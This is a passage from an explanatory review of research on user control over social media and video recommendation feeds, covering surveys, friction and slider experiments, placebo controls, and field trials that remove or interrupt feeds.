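The middle version of the home screen, with a "show more" button, may suit people who want to relax better than one would expect. One participant preferred no recommendations when they wanted to learn how to do something, but chose the "show more" version over the endless list when they wanted to take their mind off things. This is only one person's remark, but it fits the favourable case in the worked example, where people who want to relax press the button more often and so lose little by having it.

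Television researchers in the 1980s had similarly distinguished instrumental viewing, for information, from ritualised viewing, for diversion. Lukoff and colleagues conclude that YouTube serves ritualised viewing well and instrumental viewing poorly. They also warn against banning autoplay or recommendations outright, because that would probably reduce people's sense of agency on the many occasions when they just want to explore.

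An app that served both kinds of viewing would need a way to determine which one the user wanted. The user could choose with a switch between modes, as in SwitchTube, or the app could predict the choice from past behaviour. If the user had very likely come for something specific, the app could open on a search page and hide all recommendations. If the prediction was uncertain, it could show a few. Prediction would save the user a tap, but each wrong prediction would be another decision the app had made for them.

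Knowing what users want when they open YouTube also isn't enough to decide what should happen later in the session. Someone may come to unwind for twenty minutes, gladly let YouTube choose, and still resent the second hour. The finding is more useful for designing the home screen than for deciding when a feed should stop.

### Less time or different videos

The design sessions involved 13 people who had volunteered to talk about how they spent their time on YouTube. To find out how many users wanted change, Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users for the 2023 paper. They recruited through Prolific, a website that finds research participants, and advertised a survey about viewing habits without mentioning control or cutting down on viewing. All respondents had Android phones and used YouTube at least once a month.

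Of the 606 respondents, 40% said they were trying to take more control over how they spent time on YouTube. Another 8% planned to start within a month, and 4% within six months. A further 45% had no such plans and already felt in control. The researchers were surprised that so few people wanted to change but had not started, because earlier work on Facebook had described many users who kept putting it off. They speculate that YouTube users face less social pressure to stay active.

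The survey also asked what people wanted to change. Some 71% named at least one goal, including many who already felt in control, and the researchers sorted the 817 goals by type:

| Goal | Share of goals |
|---|---|
| Spend less time | 37% |
| Spend more time | 5% |
| Watch more of some type of content | 28% |
| Watch less of some type of content | 23% |
| Be more aware of one's use | 2% |
| Other | 8% |

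Of the users' goals, 51% were about different content. Among the goals to see more of something, the most common was educational or useful videos (34%), followed by new or diverse ones (18%). Among the goals to see less of something, people named meaningless videos (27%), ads (20%) and recommendations (15%). Lukoff and colleagues estimate that the screen-time tools on phones address only about 40% of the users' goals.

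The same figures give little support for the capped feed. Goals about seeing fewer recommendations make up between 3% and 4% of the total (15% of 23%). A cap might still help people who want to watch less, or who get distracted from a tutorial by the recommendations around it. But hardly anyone asked for a shorter list for its own sake, and a person who wants more science videos and less junk needs the ranking to change. People also tend to give researchers respectable answers, and some of those who asked for educational videos may not have watched them. Only 12% of the "more" goals were for entertaining videos, which seems low for YouTube.

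### What teenagers ask for

Large surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that teenagers also want more say over their feeds, though they don't dislike recommendations themselves. For *Growing up online* (2025), Euroconsumers, a group of national consumer organisations, surveyed 3,351 people aged 12 to 17 in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. Of these, 68% agreed that they wanted more control over what appeared on their social media feed, and 8% disagreed. While 57% agreed that algorithms made them spend more time on social media than they wanted to, 50% agreed that algorithms saved them time and showed them relevant content.

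It was easy to agree to wanting more control, because the question was asked without mentioning any effort or loss of convenience. Of the same teenagers, 42% said they didn't notice algorithms shaping their feed at all, and 63% felt capable of managing their time online. At least a fifth of the sample must have felt capable of this and also agreed that algorithms kept them on social media too long. A teenager can honestly give both answers, but the overlap makes it hard to tell how many have a problem that they would want a redesign to solve.

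In the Euroconsumers survey, 53% of teenagers called special default settings for minors, such as switching off notifications, autoplay and infinite scroll, very useful, and another 37% called them somewhat useful. Having apps ask young people about their interests instead of tracking them was about equally popular. But the teenagers rated most of the proposed measures highly, so these figures are better evidence of general support for the measures than of a preference for one design.

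Janta, Copping and colleagues (2026), in *Findings from the consultation with children on The Digital Fairness Act (DFA)*, report more divided opinions. The consultation was for a planned European Union law, and 4,786 children aged 12 to 17 answered it in March and April 2026. They were not a representative sample, and 71% of them lived in Germany or Romania. These were their views on three features:

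| Feature | Like it | Don't really mind | Dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling that never stops | – | – | 37% |
| Videos that start automatically | 18% | 38% | 27% |
| Apps and algorithms decide what comes next | 32% | 25% | 26% |

Endless scrolling was the most disliked feature in the consultation and algorithmic choice the most liked. Among the oldest children, 45% disliked endless scrolling, compared with 31% of the youngest. The YouTube survey seems to show the reverse, since recommendations drew the most complaints, but it asked adults whether a feature left them in control, not whether they liked it. A person can enjoy recommendations and still feel less in control because of them. The children's answers suggest that a button at the end of a short list would meet less resistance than removing recommendations.

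When asked what should happen to these features for children and teenagers, 48% wanted some kind of rule: 23% would forbid some of the features, 20% would switch them off unless a parent approved, and 5% would ban them all. Another 28% wanted to leave things as they were, and 20% weren't sure. Boys were much more likely than girls to want to keep the features (35% to 22%). The questionnaire introduced the features by saying that they "can make it harder to stop", which may have encouraged criticism, yet fewer than half asked for a rule.

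The link between control and intention probably matters for teenagers too. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that entertainment was the most common reason they gave for using TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. If many of their sessions start without a specific aim, the designs that adults wanted for cooking a turkey would often get in the way. A session's purpose can also change. One of the 11 teenagers who tried out real settings for Dong and colleagues went to YouTube for help with school assignments but sometimes got carried away watching other videos.

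Several of these teenagers expected a time limit to be stricter than it was. One thought the app would close itself, and another thought it would lock. A third asked what the use of a break was if the screen stayed on. But teenagers who say they want firm limits may not accept them in practice. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of teenagers on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai, reports that only 30–41% voluntarily use the apps' protective "Youth Mode". The others mainly consider it unnecessary or too restrictive.

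### Liking a control and using it

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a clickable mockup that looked like TikTok for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* and showed it to 19 people, most of them students or professionals in technology, research or design. It had sliders for how much each type of personal data should influence the feed, an "Adventure" setting that mixed in random posts, and "Personal Modes", which were saved groups of settings for situations such as working or relaxing.

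When participants had to keep just one feature, Adventure and Personal Modes got seven votes each. The appeal of the modes supports the earlier finding about intention, since they let one person have different feeds at work and in the evening. But six participants thought people might avoid the modes if they were time-consuming or hard to understand, and seven preferred ready-made modes to building their own. Five disliked the option to schedule random posts, and one of them pointed out that most people don't open these apps on a schedule.

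On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their control at 2.77 for the recommender systems they normally used and 4.51 for the mockup. This isn't a fair comparison. The first rating was a general impression of many real apps, including their disappointments. Participants gave the second after a guided tour of new features, with the designers' team on the call, and the mockup had no working recommender system that could disappoint them. Some participants said that just knowing the controls existed made them trust the platform more. Dong and colleagues note that even controls that work at random can make people feel more in control.

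People may also ignore controls they approve of. In *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools for shaping one's own feed, nine of ten participants kept using the ordinary buttons on each post even when they could write a request in their own words. Only four wrote a request, because participants had already got what they wanted from the other controls. Six wanted more variety or balance, or a steady supply of unfamiliar posts, but couldn't ask for it directly. One participant explained that users may not be fully aware of what they want and would like the system to provide variety without being told, which adding more buttons would not achieve.

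In the two-selves model, surveys and interviews mostly capture what the reflective self wants. Lukoff and colleagues similarly expect the participants in their studies to favour immediate rewards more in their behaviour than in their answers, a tendency economists call present bias. They also asked specifically about control over time, which may have led participants to value control more highly.

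For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 a mock social media feed and compared what they engaged with to what they said they wanted. The 20 people in the final sample said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that assesses news outlets, rated as unreliable. The researchers had selected people who showed a gap between stated preferences and behaviour, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the gap is, though they turned away only four people for not having one. Participants mostly blamed the gap on algorithms that put engagement before quality. They may well be right, but the answers about willpower in the YouTube survey are a reason not to rely on their explanation alone.

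Kim and colleagues then asked the same people to build a feed for an imaginary person, partly so that they would be less tempted to give answers that made them look good. The participants' feeds had more reliable sources than a comparison feed designed to maximise engagement, and participants judged their own feeds more satisfying. They also kept some entertaining and personally relevant posts, which suggests that they weren't just trying to impress the researchers. But they were choosing calmly for somebody else, and none of them had to use the feed when they were tired.

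## Short experiments on friction, sliders and settings

Experiments can put people in front of a working feed, if only for a few minutes. Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024), in *Design Frictions on Social Media*, gave 30 university students a made-up app containing 30 posts on subjects such as cooking, sport and yoga. Half could scroll freely. The others had to press one of four reactions, such as "Like" or "Inspiring!", or a "not interested" button to see the next post.

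The researchers asked everyone to browse as they normally would and didn't mention a memory test. Afterwards they distracted the students with another task, then showed them 20 posts from the feed mixed with 10 new ones and asked which they had seen before. They scored each student's memory as:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of old posts that the student recognised, F is the share of new posts that the student wrongly called old, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Subtracting z(F) stops people from scoring well by calling everything old. Students who had to react averaged 2.89, and those who scrolled freely averaged 1.20. If two students each wrongly called one new post in ten old, the one who scored 1.20 would have recognised about 47% of the old posts, and the one who scored 2.89 about 95%.

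That is a big effect for such a small change, but the students who had to react took 8.67 minutes to get through the posts, compared with 3.33 minutes for those who could scroll freely. Of the 15 who had to react, 10 agreed that it made them pay more attention and 8 found it frustrating. Only 3 wanted to see the feature on more platforms. One participant disliked it because he was a "lurker" who prefers to read without leaving a trace.

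### Is remembering posts the same as using an app mindfully?

Ruiz and colleagues chose to measure recall because of research on normative dissociation, an everyday state of absorption in which people lose awareness of themselves and of time, and later can't remember what they did. Drivers who arrive home with no memory of the road have experienced it. If mindless scrolling is like this, better recall should indicate less mindless scrolling.

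The result is hard to interpret because the students who had to react spent about 17 seconds on each post, while the free scrollers spent under 7. Anyone who looks at a post for more than twice as long will probably remember it better, whatever their state of mind. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time might help explain the result. A third group that had to wait ten seconds at each post, with nothing to press, would have helped to separate the effect of reacting from the effect of slowing down.

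Even without this problem, recall would measure attention rather than autonomy, since people can clearly remember an evening of videos they regret. Recall is a fair measure for people who come to learn something, and 70% of the students said it was important to remember what they engaged with. It is a much less useful measure for sessions meant for relaxing.

The experiment also couldn't show whether friction makes people scroll less. Everyone went through the same 30 posts, so friction could only lengthen the session. On a real platform, forced reactions might spoil the data that the ranking depends on. Pressing "Like" just to get to the next post reveals little about what a person likes, and pressing "not interested" to skip ahead may give a false signal.

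Ruiz and colleagues suggest asking for a reaction only every five or ten posts, which would be closer to the "load more" button that Monge Roffarello and De Luca tested on TikTok. Their 20 participants, aged 21 to 28, logged into their own accounts and tried four versions of the feed in varying order. The results were:

| Version of TikTok | Sense of agency | Average overestimate of session length |
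|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| "Load more" button | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Click-to-play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Click-to-play raised the agency score by 0.69, or about 0.7 of the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of participants' scores on the ordinary feed. The "load more" button raised the score by 0.19, which could easily be chance in a group this small, and adding the button to click-to-play did not raise it further. Monge Roffarello and De Luca caution that the difference between the two designs may reflect how much friction each adds, since click-to-play requires a tap for every video.

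The time estimates are weaker evidence because they varied so much between people that the averages mean little. Participants also overestimated how long they had spent, whereas absorbed people usually underestimate it. The researchers suggest that a rapid series of unrelated videos may feel busy and fragmented rather than absorbing. If so, a smaller error in the estimates doesn't necessarily mean more agency.

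A "load more" button is supposed to give people a chance to stop, but in this experiment the researcher ended every session after 4 to 12 minutes. Participants could say how the button felt, but they never had to decide whether to keep watching, so the button's weak result isn't strong evidence against it.

### Sliders and the effort they take

Unlike friction, which changes how people move through a list, a slider can change the list itself. In one study, users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by researchers, could adjust the popularity and age of the films it recommended. Wu and colleagues, in their review of earlier controls, associate adjustable popularity and recency with greater satisfaction.

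The arithmetic is similar to the value model behind Instagram's feed, except that the user sets a weight. In a simple version:

score = predicted rating + a × popularity

Suppose that an obscure film has a predicted rating of 4.5 and a popularity of 0.2, while a hit has a predicted rating of 4.2 and a popularity of 0.9. With the slider at a = 0, the obscure film ranks first. At a = 1 the hit wins by 5.1 to 4.7, and the order changes at about a = 0.43. (The numbers are invented.)

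Popularity and age suit a slider because users can check them. Anyone who asks for newer films and gets a list from the 1950s will notice. Users would find it much harder to tell whether a slider for "interaction patterns", like one in the TikTok mockup that Wu and colleagues tested, had done anything. Choosing a film also suits sliders unusually well, because a minute spent on settings is short compared with the two hours of a good film. On TikTok, a user could watch several videos in that minute.

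In *Effects of Personal Characteristics in Control-oriented User Interfaces for Music Recommender Systems*, Jin, Tintarev and colleagues (2019) studied three levels of control. At the lowest level, listeners respond to the recommended songs. At the middle level, they edit the profile on which the system bases its suggestions, such as a list of their most-played songs. At the highest level, they change weights in the algorithm. In the first of three experiments, combining several levels tended to make listeners accept more of the recommendations without increasing their cognitive load, or mental effort. Designers often worry that more controls will increase this load, and earlier research had suggested that a high level of control could do so.

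Listeners with more musical knowledge and experience were also more accepting of the recommendations, partly because they thought the recommendations were better, so the results may not apply to everyone. Jin and colleagues mention earlier findings that novices prefer simple controls, and that people who don't know a subject may struggle to use controls based on its attributes. For example, someone who can't say what tempo they like would get little use from a tempo slider.

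A test of *PILOT*, a tool for building Bluesky feeds, produced a similar result about effort. Ten people compared three sets of controls, with each larger set including everything in the smaller ones. The larger sets didn't necessarily feel like more work, because participants used broad controls to set the direction, buttons on posts to refine the results, and filters to remove things. Their experience depended more on whether they could check what a control had done and fix any mistakes. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the result suggests that the number of controls is a poor predictor of how hard a feed will be to manage.

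Showing people what their actions do may also change how they act. *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* (2020) combined a laboratory study with a large online experiment. The researchers varied how quickly the system responded when someone liked an item, and whether it highlighted what changed. People preferred a design that previewed the effect of a like and highlighted the changes. They rated it more transparent and became more selective about what they liked.

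This greater selectivity is more interesting than the ratings because it is a change in behaviour. A person who sees that liking one cat video will bring in five more has a reason to think before pressing. Each like is then a little less of a reflex and more of a stated preference, so the recommender system may get better data from fewer likes. However, a platform that ranks by engagement would record this improvement as a fall in engagement.

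### Explanations without a choice

An explanation gives people information about a system but no power over it. Telling users that an app tracks their searches, while offering no way to refuse, might even leave them feeling less empowered than if it had said nothing. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, designed an experiment that could test this. They planned to assign 500 people at random to one of five versions of a news site:

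- no explanation and no control;
- a notice about the use of personal data, which people can only read;
- the same notice with a choice to accept or decline;
- the read-only notice, plus a control for what share of the news an algorithm should recommend;
- the notice, the choice to decline and the control over the share.

Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of an explanation alone. Comparing the read-only notice with the fourth version would show how much people gain from having some control over the outcome, and the third version would show whether some control over their data helps as much.

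However, all five versions lead to the same 12 headlines, even for someone who asks for no algorithmic recommendations. The researchers had a good reason to keep the headlines the same, because people might otherwise rate the site by the news instead of the controls. But since the controls don't change the headlines, if people who use them report more agency, that shows the effect of *believing* they influenced the outcome, not the effect of influencing it.

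### Settings that don't work

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and her colleagues showed people a Twitter feed with a slider for popularity. The slider worked for some viewers, but for others it filled the feed at random, whatever setting they chose. The researchers studied people's responses through interviews and an online experiment. Even the random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a 7-point scale, compared with no slider.

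When the feed contained posts that didn't fit the setting, people easily found reasons why those posts fitted after all, and they often blamed themselves for the mismatch. They did this with the working slider too. Another part of the research covered the controls that people already had on their own social media. *The Illusion of Control* reports that using them had little effect on satisfaction, and that users often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

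The researchers called the random slider a placebo, but it did change the feed by shuffling it, whereas a sugar pill does nothing to the body. People might have been happier because a shuffled feed is more varied, because they enjoy clicking on things, or because they like having a control available even if they never touch it. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment to test these explanations against the idea that people saw an improvement because they expected one.

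The researchers recruited from a random sample of American adults and analysed the answers of 762 people, who each browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. One group had a working popularity slider, and another had a slider that shuffled the posts. Two groups had no control, one with posts in date order and the other with posts shuffled. A fifth group had a button that swapped the first two threads, which gave people something to click but hardly changed the feed.

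Neither shuffling the feed nor the swap button made people happier. Hsu and colleagues estimated that providing a setting raised satisfaction by 0.13 points on the 7-point scale, and very probably by less than 0.45. Only about 30% of those who had a slider used it. The gains appeared among those people, which fits the explanation based on expectations.

The most awkward result for other research concerns felt control. Using the working slider multiplied the likelihood of a high rating for control by an estimated 1.3, and using the fake one multiplied it by an estimated 1.5. The two ranges of uncertainty overlap almost entirely, so nobody should conclude that fake sliders are better. But a researcher who saw only these ratings would have had no way to tell which slider worked. (People also decided for themselves whether to use the slider, so these estimates depend on statistical adjustments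 for differences between users and non-users.)

The effect on satisfaction was much smaller than in 2018. Hsu and colleagues first suspected their sample, because most participants in the main experiment had browsed a generic feed instead of their own. They ran follow-up experiments and analysed 123 people who used their own Twitter feeds, some of whom had a slider with no explanation, as in the original study. The effect remained small. The best remaining explanation is that the original system showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider, even a random one, let people see more posts, so the "placebo" may have been useful. With an endless feed, people could see more posts just by scrolling.

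The follow-up also showed that the questions were ambiguous. People who had a slider but didn't use it felt more in control than people without one, but they didn't enjoy the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these non-users took "I felt in control" to mean that they *could* have changed the feed, while people who used the slider took it to mean that they *had* changed it.

Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, showed people identical posts from a fictional platform and offered half of them a filter for toxic politics. Those who got the offer were more satisfied with the platform. But the people who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who had no choice. In a follow-up, people who saw only positive posts also gave higher hostility ratings than people who saw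 a mixture. Alqabandi and colleagues think the choice raised expectations, so people looked at the posts more critically or rated them harshly to train the algorithm.

The filter would have looked like a success if the researchers had asked only about the platform and like a failure if they had asked only about the posts, even though the posts were the same in both cases.

### Separating felt control from actual control

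A study that measures only how in control users feel can't show whether a slider, button or setting works or only seems to. A large sample doesn't solve this, because it only makes the estimate of that feeling more precise.

The problem doesn't affect all designs equally. A "load more" button visibly stops the feed until the user presses it, so users can tell whether it works. But participants can usually tell which version of an app the researchers have changed, and they may guess that it is supposed to give them more control and answer accordingly. The posters for the study by Ruiz and colleagues even advertised research on "mindful social media use and digital well-being".

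Experimenters can deal with expectations by including a fake control, and with the side effects of the fake control by including its effects without the control. Four of the groups in the experiment by Hsu and colleagues follow this logic. Here are some invented satisfaction scores to show how it works, assuming for simplicity that everyone with a slider uses it:

| Control on the screen | What the feed does | Satisfaction out of 7 |
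|---|---|---|
| None | Stays in its usual order | 4.0 |
| None | Shows shuffled posts | 4.1 |
| Fake slider | Shows shuffled posts | 4.7 |
| Working slider | Changes as the label promises | 5.0 |

A study that compared only the working slider with the usual feed would report a gain of 1.0. With all four groups, researchers can see that 0.1 of that gain comes from shuffling, 0.6 from the appearance of control and only 0.3 from the slider actually working.

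This still explains only why people are satisfied. To measure actual control, researchers could ask each participant to write down a goal, such as "less football", before touching any settings, and then count football posts before and after the settings change. They could also ask participants to guess whether their slider was real. If people with fake sliders say "real" as often as people with real ones, ratings of felt control give almost no information about whether the sliders work.

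A study that used both measures could find four kinds of result: people get what they asked for and notice, get it without noticing, don't get it and know they didn't, or don't get it but feel in control anyway. Stray and colleagues raise the second possibility about controls with large effects. A rating of felt control alone doesn't separate the first group from the last, although a platform could most easily exploit the last. For a capped feed, the equivalent would be to ask people beforehand how long they want to stay, then let them leave when they like.

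### From one session to months of use

Short experiments are good for testing whether people understand a control and which part of a design has an immediate effect. Researchers can assign people at random and keep the posts identical. They can also include fake controls, which would be hard to justify on someone's real account for a year. A slider that confuses people in the laboratory will probably confuse them at home too.

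But some of the most important effects take time to appear. The frustration that Ruiz and colleagues measured could fade as people got used to reacting, or it could build until they deleted the app. Expectations can also wear off. Hsu and colleagues warn that trust in settings is fragile and that people who have lost it may see no improvement even when a control works. Their slider also changed the feed at once, whereas a button such as "see less like this" works over an unknown period, so people have far less chance to connect pressing it with changes in their feed. Researchers need audits to find out what such buttons do on real platforms. These compare feeds from accounts where the button is pressed with feeds from accounts where it isn't.

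Laboratory experiments also remove most of the reasons people lose control of their app use. Participants come by appointment, use the app because a researcher has asked them to, and aren't avoiding work or lying awake. They also can't switch the feature off or move to an app without friction. Testing those responses requires field experiments in which people use apps with added friction on their own devices for weeks.

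Habit may be the most serious thing that short experiments on click-to-expand buttons leave out, because the buttons stop helping once people press them as automatically as they scroll. In the TikTok experiment, participants using the "load more" version scrolled about once every 17 seconds, so even a 12-minute session covered only about 42 videos. Someone who watches for an hour a day at that pace would see more than 6,000 in a month. If people do start pressing the button without thinking, it will probably happen long after the experiment has ended.

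## Field experiments that remove, limit or interrupt the feed

*'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2020) describes a six-week field experiment on what students do when their Facebook news feed is removed.

### Facebook without its news feed

The researchers recruited 58 students at the University of Oxford who felt that Facebook often distracted them, and randomly assigned them to three groups. For one group, a browser extension hid the news feed but not messages, groups or events. The second group kept the feed, but the extension asked them why they had opened Facebook, and one to three minutes later a banner reminded them of their answer. The banner kept growing until they pressed a snooze button. The third group got a placebo, a white background instead of a light grey one.

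Hiding the feed was an obvious thing to test, since 27 of the 50 self-control extensions for Facebook that the researchers found in the Chrome store did it. The students used Facebook as normal for two weeks, had the changed version for two weeks, and then went back to normal for another two. Logs from their laptops show what happened in the middle fortnight compared with the first:

| Measure | Goal reminders | Hidden feed |
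|---|---|---|
| Median time per day | 27 min 14 s → 15 min 5 s | No clear change |
| Median visits per day | 29.4 → 10.6 | No clear change |
| Average length of a visit | No clear change | 72 s → 56 s |
| Scrolling | Down 42% | Down 73% |
| Median number of likes | No clear change | 16 → 7 |

Students without a feed opened Facebook about as often as before but left sooner. Several said they now messaged friends or looked up something specific instead of scrolling. They scrolled less partly because they had less to scroll through, though Facebook's other pages still scrolled as usual. Each of these two groups had only about 15 people with usable logs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change in total time.

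The students disagreed about whether the changes made them feel more in control. In interviews, both groups said they found it easier to stick to what they had come to Facebook to do. One student compared the reminder to being snapped out of a trance. But the reminders appeared even when students only wanted to send a message, and many found them annoying. Some said they used Facebook less partly because it had become unpleasant, which isn't much of a gain in autonomy. One student got used to dismissing the banner and sometimes stayed on "just out of spite". Students without a feed were less irritated, but some worried about missing out, because the feed was how they kept up with friends.

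All three groups tended to score lower on a questionnaire about overusing Facebook during the middle fortnight, and the drop was statistically clearest in the placebo group, which had only been given a white background. Answering surveys about distraction probably made people think about their habits. The white background didn't noticeably change the placebo group's logged use, so the changes in behaviour are more convincing than the overuse scores.

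Lyngs and colleagues expect hiding the feed to work better than reminders for most people. Their reasoning resembles the two-selves model, in that a reminder helps the reflective self resist temptation, while hiding the feed removes the temptation. Their data don't show this yet, since the reminders reduced time spent more clearly.

Some effects lasted through the final two weeks, after the researchers had switched off the extension and Facebook had returned to normal. The reminder group still visited only 9.8 times a day, and several students said they had got into the habit of asking themselves why they were opening the site. The students who had lost their feed reported less passive browsing than at the start, and some found the feed less interesting when it came back. Two weeks is too short to tell whether a habit will last.

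These logs cover laptops only. Lyngs and colleagues asked students whether the changes had affected how they used Facebook on their phones compared with their laptops. In the reminder group, 86% said yes, as did 57% of the group without a feed and 6% of the placebo group. Some chose to check the feed on their phones, and said having to get the phone out made them more deliberate about it. So part of the 12 minutes a day that the reminders saved may have moved to phones, and nobody measured how much.

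Kollnig, Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Imagining, Studying and Realising A Less Harmful App Ecosystem*, explain that researchers often run such trials on desktop computers because phone apps are hard to alter. Google keeps apps that interfere with other apps out of its store. Kollnig and colleagues built a tool that modifies Android apps, for example by removing the "stories" bar from Twitter, but users had to connect the phone to a laptop to apply the changes. The reliance on desktop trials leaves a serious gap in the evidence, because people spend more time on their phones than on their computers.

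### A redesigned Twitter and a screen-time tool

For *Monitoring Screen Time or Redesigning It?*, Zhang, Lukoff and colleagues (2022) built Chirp, a modified version of an open-source Twitter client for Android, to compare internal mechanisms with external ones. They chose Chirp's features after surveying 129 Twitter users and holding a workshop with four designers.

Chirp had four internal features:

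- Custom lists replaced the main feed with separate feeds of accounts that the user had grouped, such as "sports" or "news".
- A label saying "You're all caught up" marked the point where new tweets ended and old ones began.
- A filter could hide retweets, replies or original tweets.
- A blocker removed recommended tweets.

It also had two external features, a page of usage statistics and a pop-up that appeared after 20 minutes with an option to close the app. Each participant used four versions for a week each, in varying order: one with no added features, one with the internal features, one with the external features, and one with all six. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of each set separately and check whether the sets interfere with each other.

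While using Chirp, people answered a prompt by rating how in control they felt from 1 to 5. The internal features raised the ratings slightly, and the increase was unlikely to be due to chance. The external features had no clear effect on the ratings, and neither set of features changed how long people spent in the app.

The tool didn't reduce screen time, but only 6 of the 31 people in the final sample wanted to use Twitter less. Another 6 wanted to use it more, and the other 19 were happy with their current use. Interviewees said that lists improved their time on Twitter because they no longer had to scroll past tweets they didn't care about. For some that meant using Twitter less, and for others more.

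Of these features, the "caught up" label is the most like the end of a page. People can still scroll past it, but they spent significantly less time on tweets they had already seen when it was there. Eight of the 11 people interviewed said it helped them feel in control. They already wanted to avoid rereading yesterday's tweets, and the label gave them the information to do so. It would do less for someone on TikTok, where new videos never run out.

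Six of the 11 interviewees strongly disliked the 20-minute pop-up. One had set aside half an hour to read a list they had made, and found the interruption patronising. Many thought such tools would be good for other people, who had less self-control. They may be right, given how few of them wanted to cut down, or they may have the same self-serving bias that Lukoff and colleagues suspected in their YouTube survey.

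The trial compared only these features, and a better-timed reminder might have done well. Participants also knew what had changed, because each week began with a tutorial on the new features. But expectations alone don't easily explain the result, since the external features came with a tutorial too. A bigger problem is that the recommended tweets weren't realistic. Twitter didn't give outside developers access to its personalised recommendations, so Chirp inserted one tweet from a trending hashtag for every ten ordinary tweets. People will miss these tweets less than recommendations chosen for them.

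### Buttons, limits and pauses in daily use

Carnegie Mellon University's *Purpose Mode Helps Social Media Users Stay Focused* tested a click-to-expand button alongside other changes during ordinary browsing. Its browser extension lets people turn off attention-capturing features on X, Facebook, LinkedIn and YouTube. They can replace infinite scroll with a "show more" button, stop videos from playing automatically, and clear the sidebars. In the first week of the study, 29 participants reported feeling distracted about 28% of the time. In the second week, when they had Purpose Mode, they reported feeling distracted 7% of the time.

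Everyone used the ordinary sites first and the extension second, so some of the fall by three quarters could come from novelty, from a week of answering questions about distraction, or from knowing what the extension was for. The white background at Oxford shows that such influences can shift people's answers, though nothing suggests that they could account for a fall this large. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the button from the effects of the quieter sidebars and the lack of autoplay.

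None of these trials separately tested a numerical cap followed by a "show more" button, so the case for showing three suggestions, or ten, still depends on theory, design sessions and the results of related designs. One of the Oxford students proposed a similar but stricter design, in which users would see ten posts and then have to wait until the next hour for more.

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 field study by their co-author Alexis Hiniker and others, which found that removing autoplay helped children manage their YouTube use as effectively as adding parental controls did. This is encouraging for internal mechanisms, because parental controls require someone to set and enforce a rule, while removing autoplay does not. However, adults watching alone may respond differently from children, who have a parent around.

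Limits can also target part of an app. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, a 2024 paper, cites a trial in which people could limit single features, such as the feed. Those limits reduced passive use more than limits on whole apps did. *Bonsai*, a 2025 paper about personalised feeds, describes an earlier tool called MyTime, which people used to schedule their use of apps they considered a poor use of time. Their use of those apps fell by 21%, while their use of apps they found useful stayed the same. A tool that limits apps from outside can therefore be fairly precise if users choose what it limits.

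Other tools act before the feed appears. The phone app one sec makes people wait a moment and prompts them to breathe when they open an app they have selected. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) studied its everyday use and found that most people apply it to social media. Over time, users tried to open those apps less often but went ahead with a larger share of their attempts. The researchers interpret this as more intentional use.

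That is plausible, because people who have stopped opening Instagram by reflex will mostly open it when they mean to. But the same pattern could appear if people got used to the pause and waited it out without thinking. Suppose that somebody starts with 20 attempts a day and goes ahead with 14 of them, or 70%, and later makes 15 attempts and goes ahead with 12, or 80%. Here are two invented explanations for the later figures:

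| | Deliberate attempts | Reflex attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10, all go ahead | 10, of which 4 go ahead | 14 of 20 |
| Later, if the reflex has weakened | 10, all go ahead | 5, of which 2 go ahead | 12 of 15 |
| Later, if the pause has lost its effect | 5, all go ahead | 10, of which 7 go ahead | 12 of 15 |

The last two rows have identical totals. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by occasionally asking people, just after the pause, whether they had meant to open the app. A trial of a "show more" button would have the same problem, because a rising share of presses could mean that people were choosing more carefully or that they had started pressing without making a choice.

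A pause before the app opens also leaves the feed itself unchanged. Someone who opens Instagram to answer a message still sees the recommendations, and many of the Oxford students said that was where they forgot why they had opened the app.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In all the trials described so far, researchers or users changed the app from outside the platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a change that a platform made to its own ranking. One of China's largest short-video apps, with over 400 million daily users, asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. It ran the campaign as a randomised experiment from April 29 to May 6, 2022, with 10% of its users in the treatment group.

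For those users, the app added a bonus to the score of every reminder video between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

Here f is the usual personalised score and b is the bonus, whose size the platform kept secret. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the app is about to send a user the ten highest-scoring videos, and the tenth scores 0.60. A reminder that scores 0.55 would normally be left out, but a bonus of 0.10 raises its score to 0.65, which puts it in the feed. Each user's bonus ended after they received one reminder. The campaign therefore directly changed at most about one of the 400 or so videos that a typical user gets in a day.

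Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. For a typical user, who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, 2.18% is a little over two minutes. People who never opened the app in the small hours showed no effect, as expected if the bonus caused the increase.

Most treated users never got a reminder, because they weren't on the app at night or because the bonus wasn't big enough. Reminders reached 18.48% of the treatment group and 2.26% of the control group, a difference of 16.22 percentage points. If the experiment affected people only through these extra reminders, the whole increase must come from that 16.22%:

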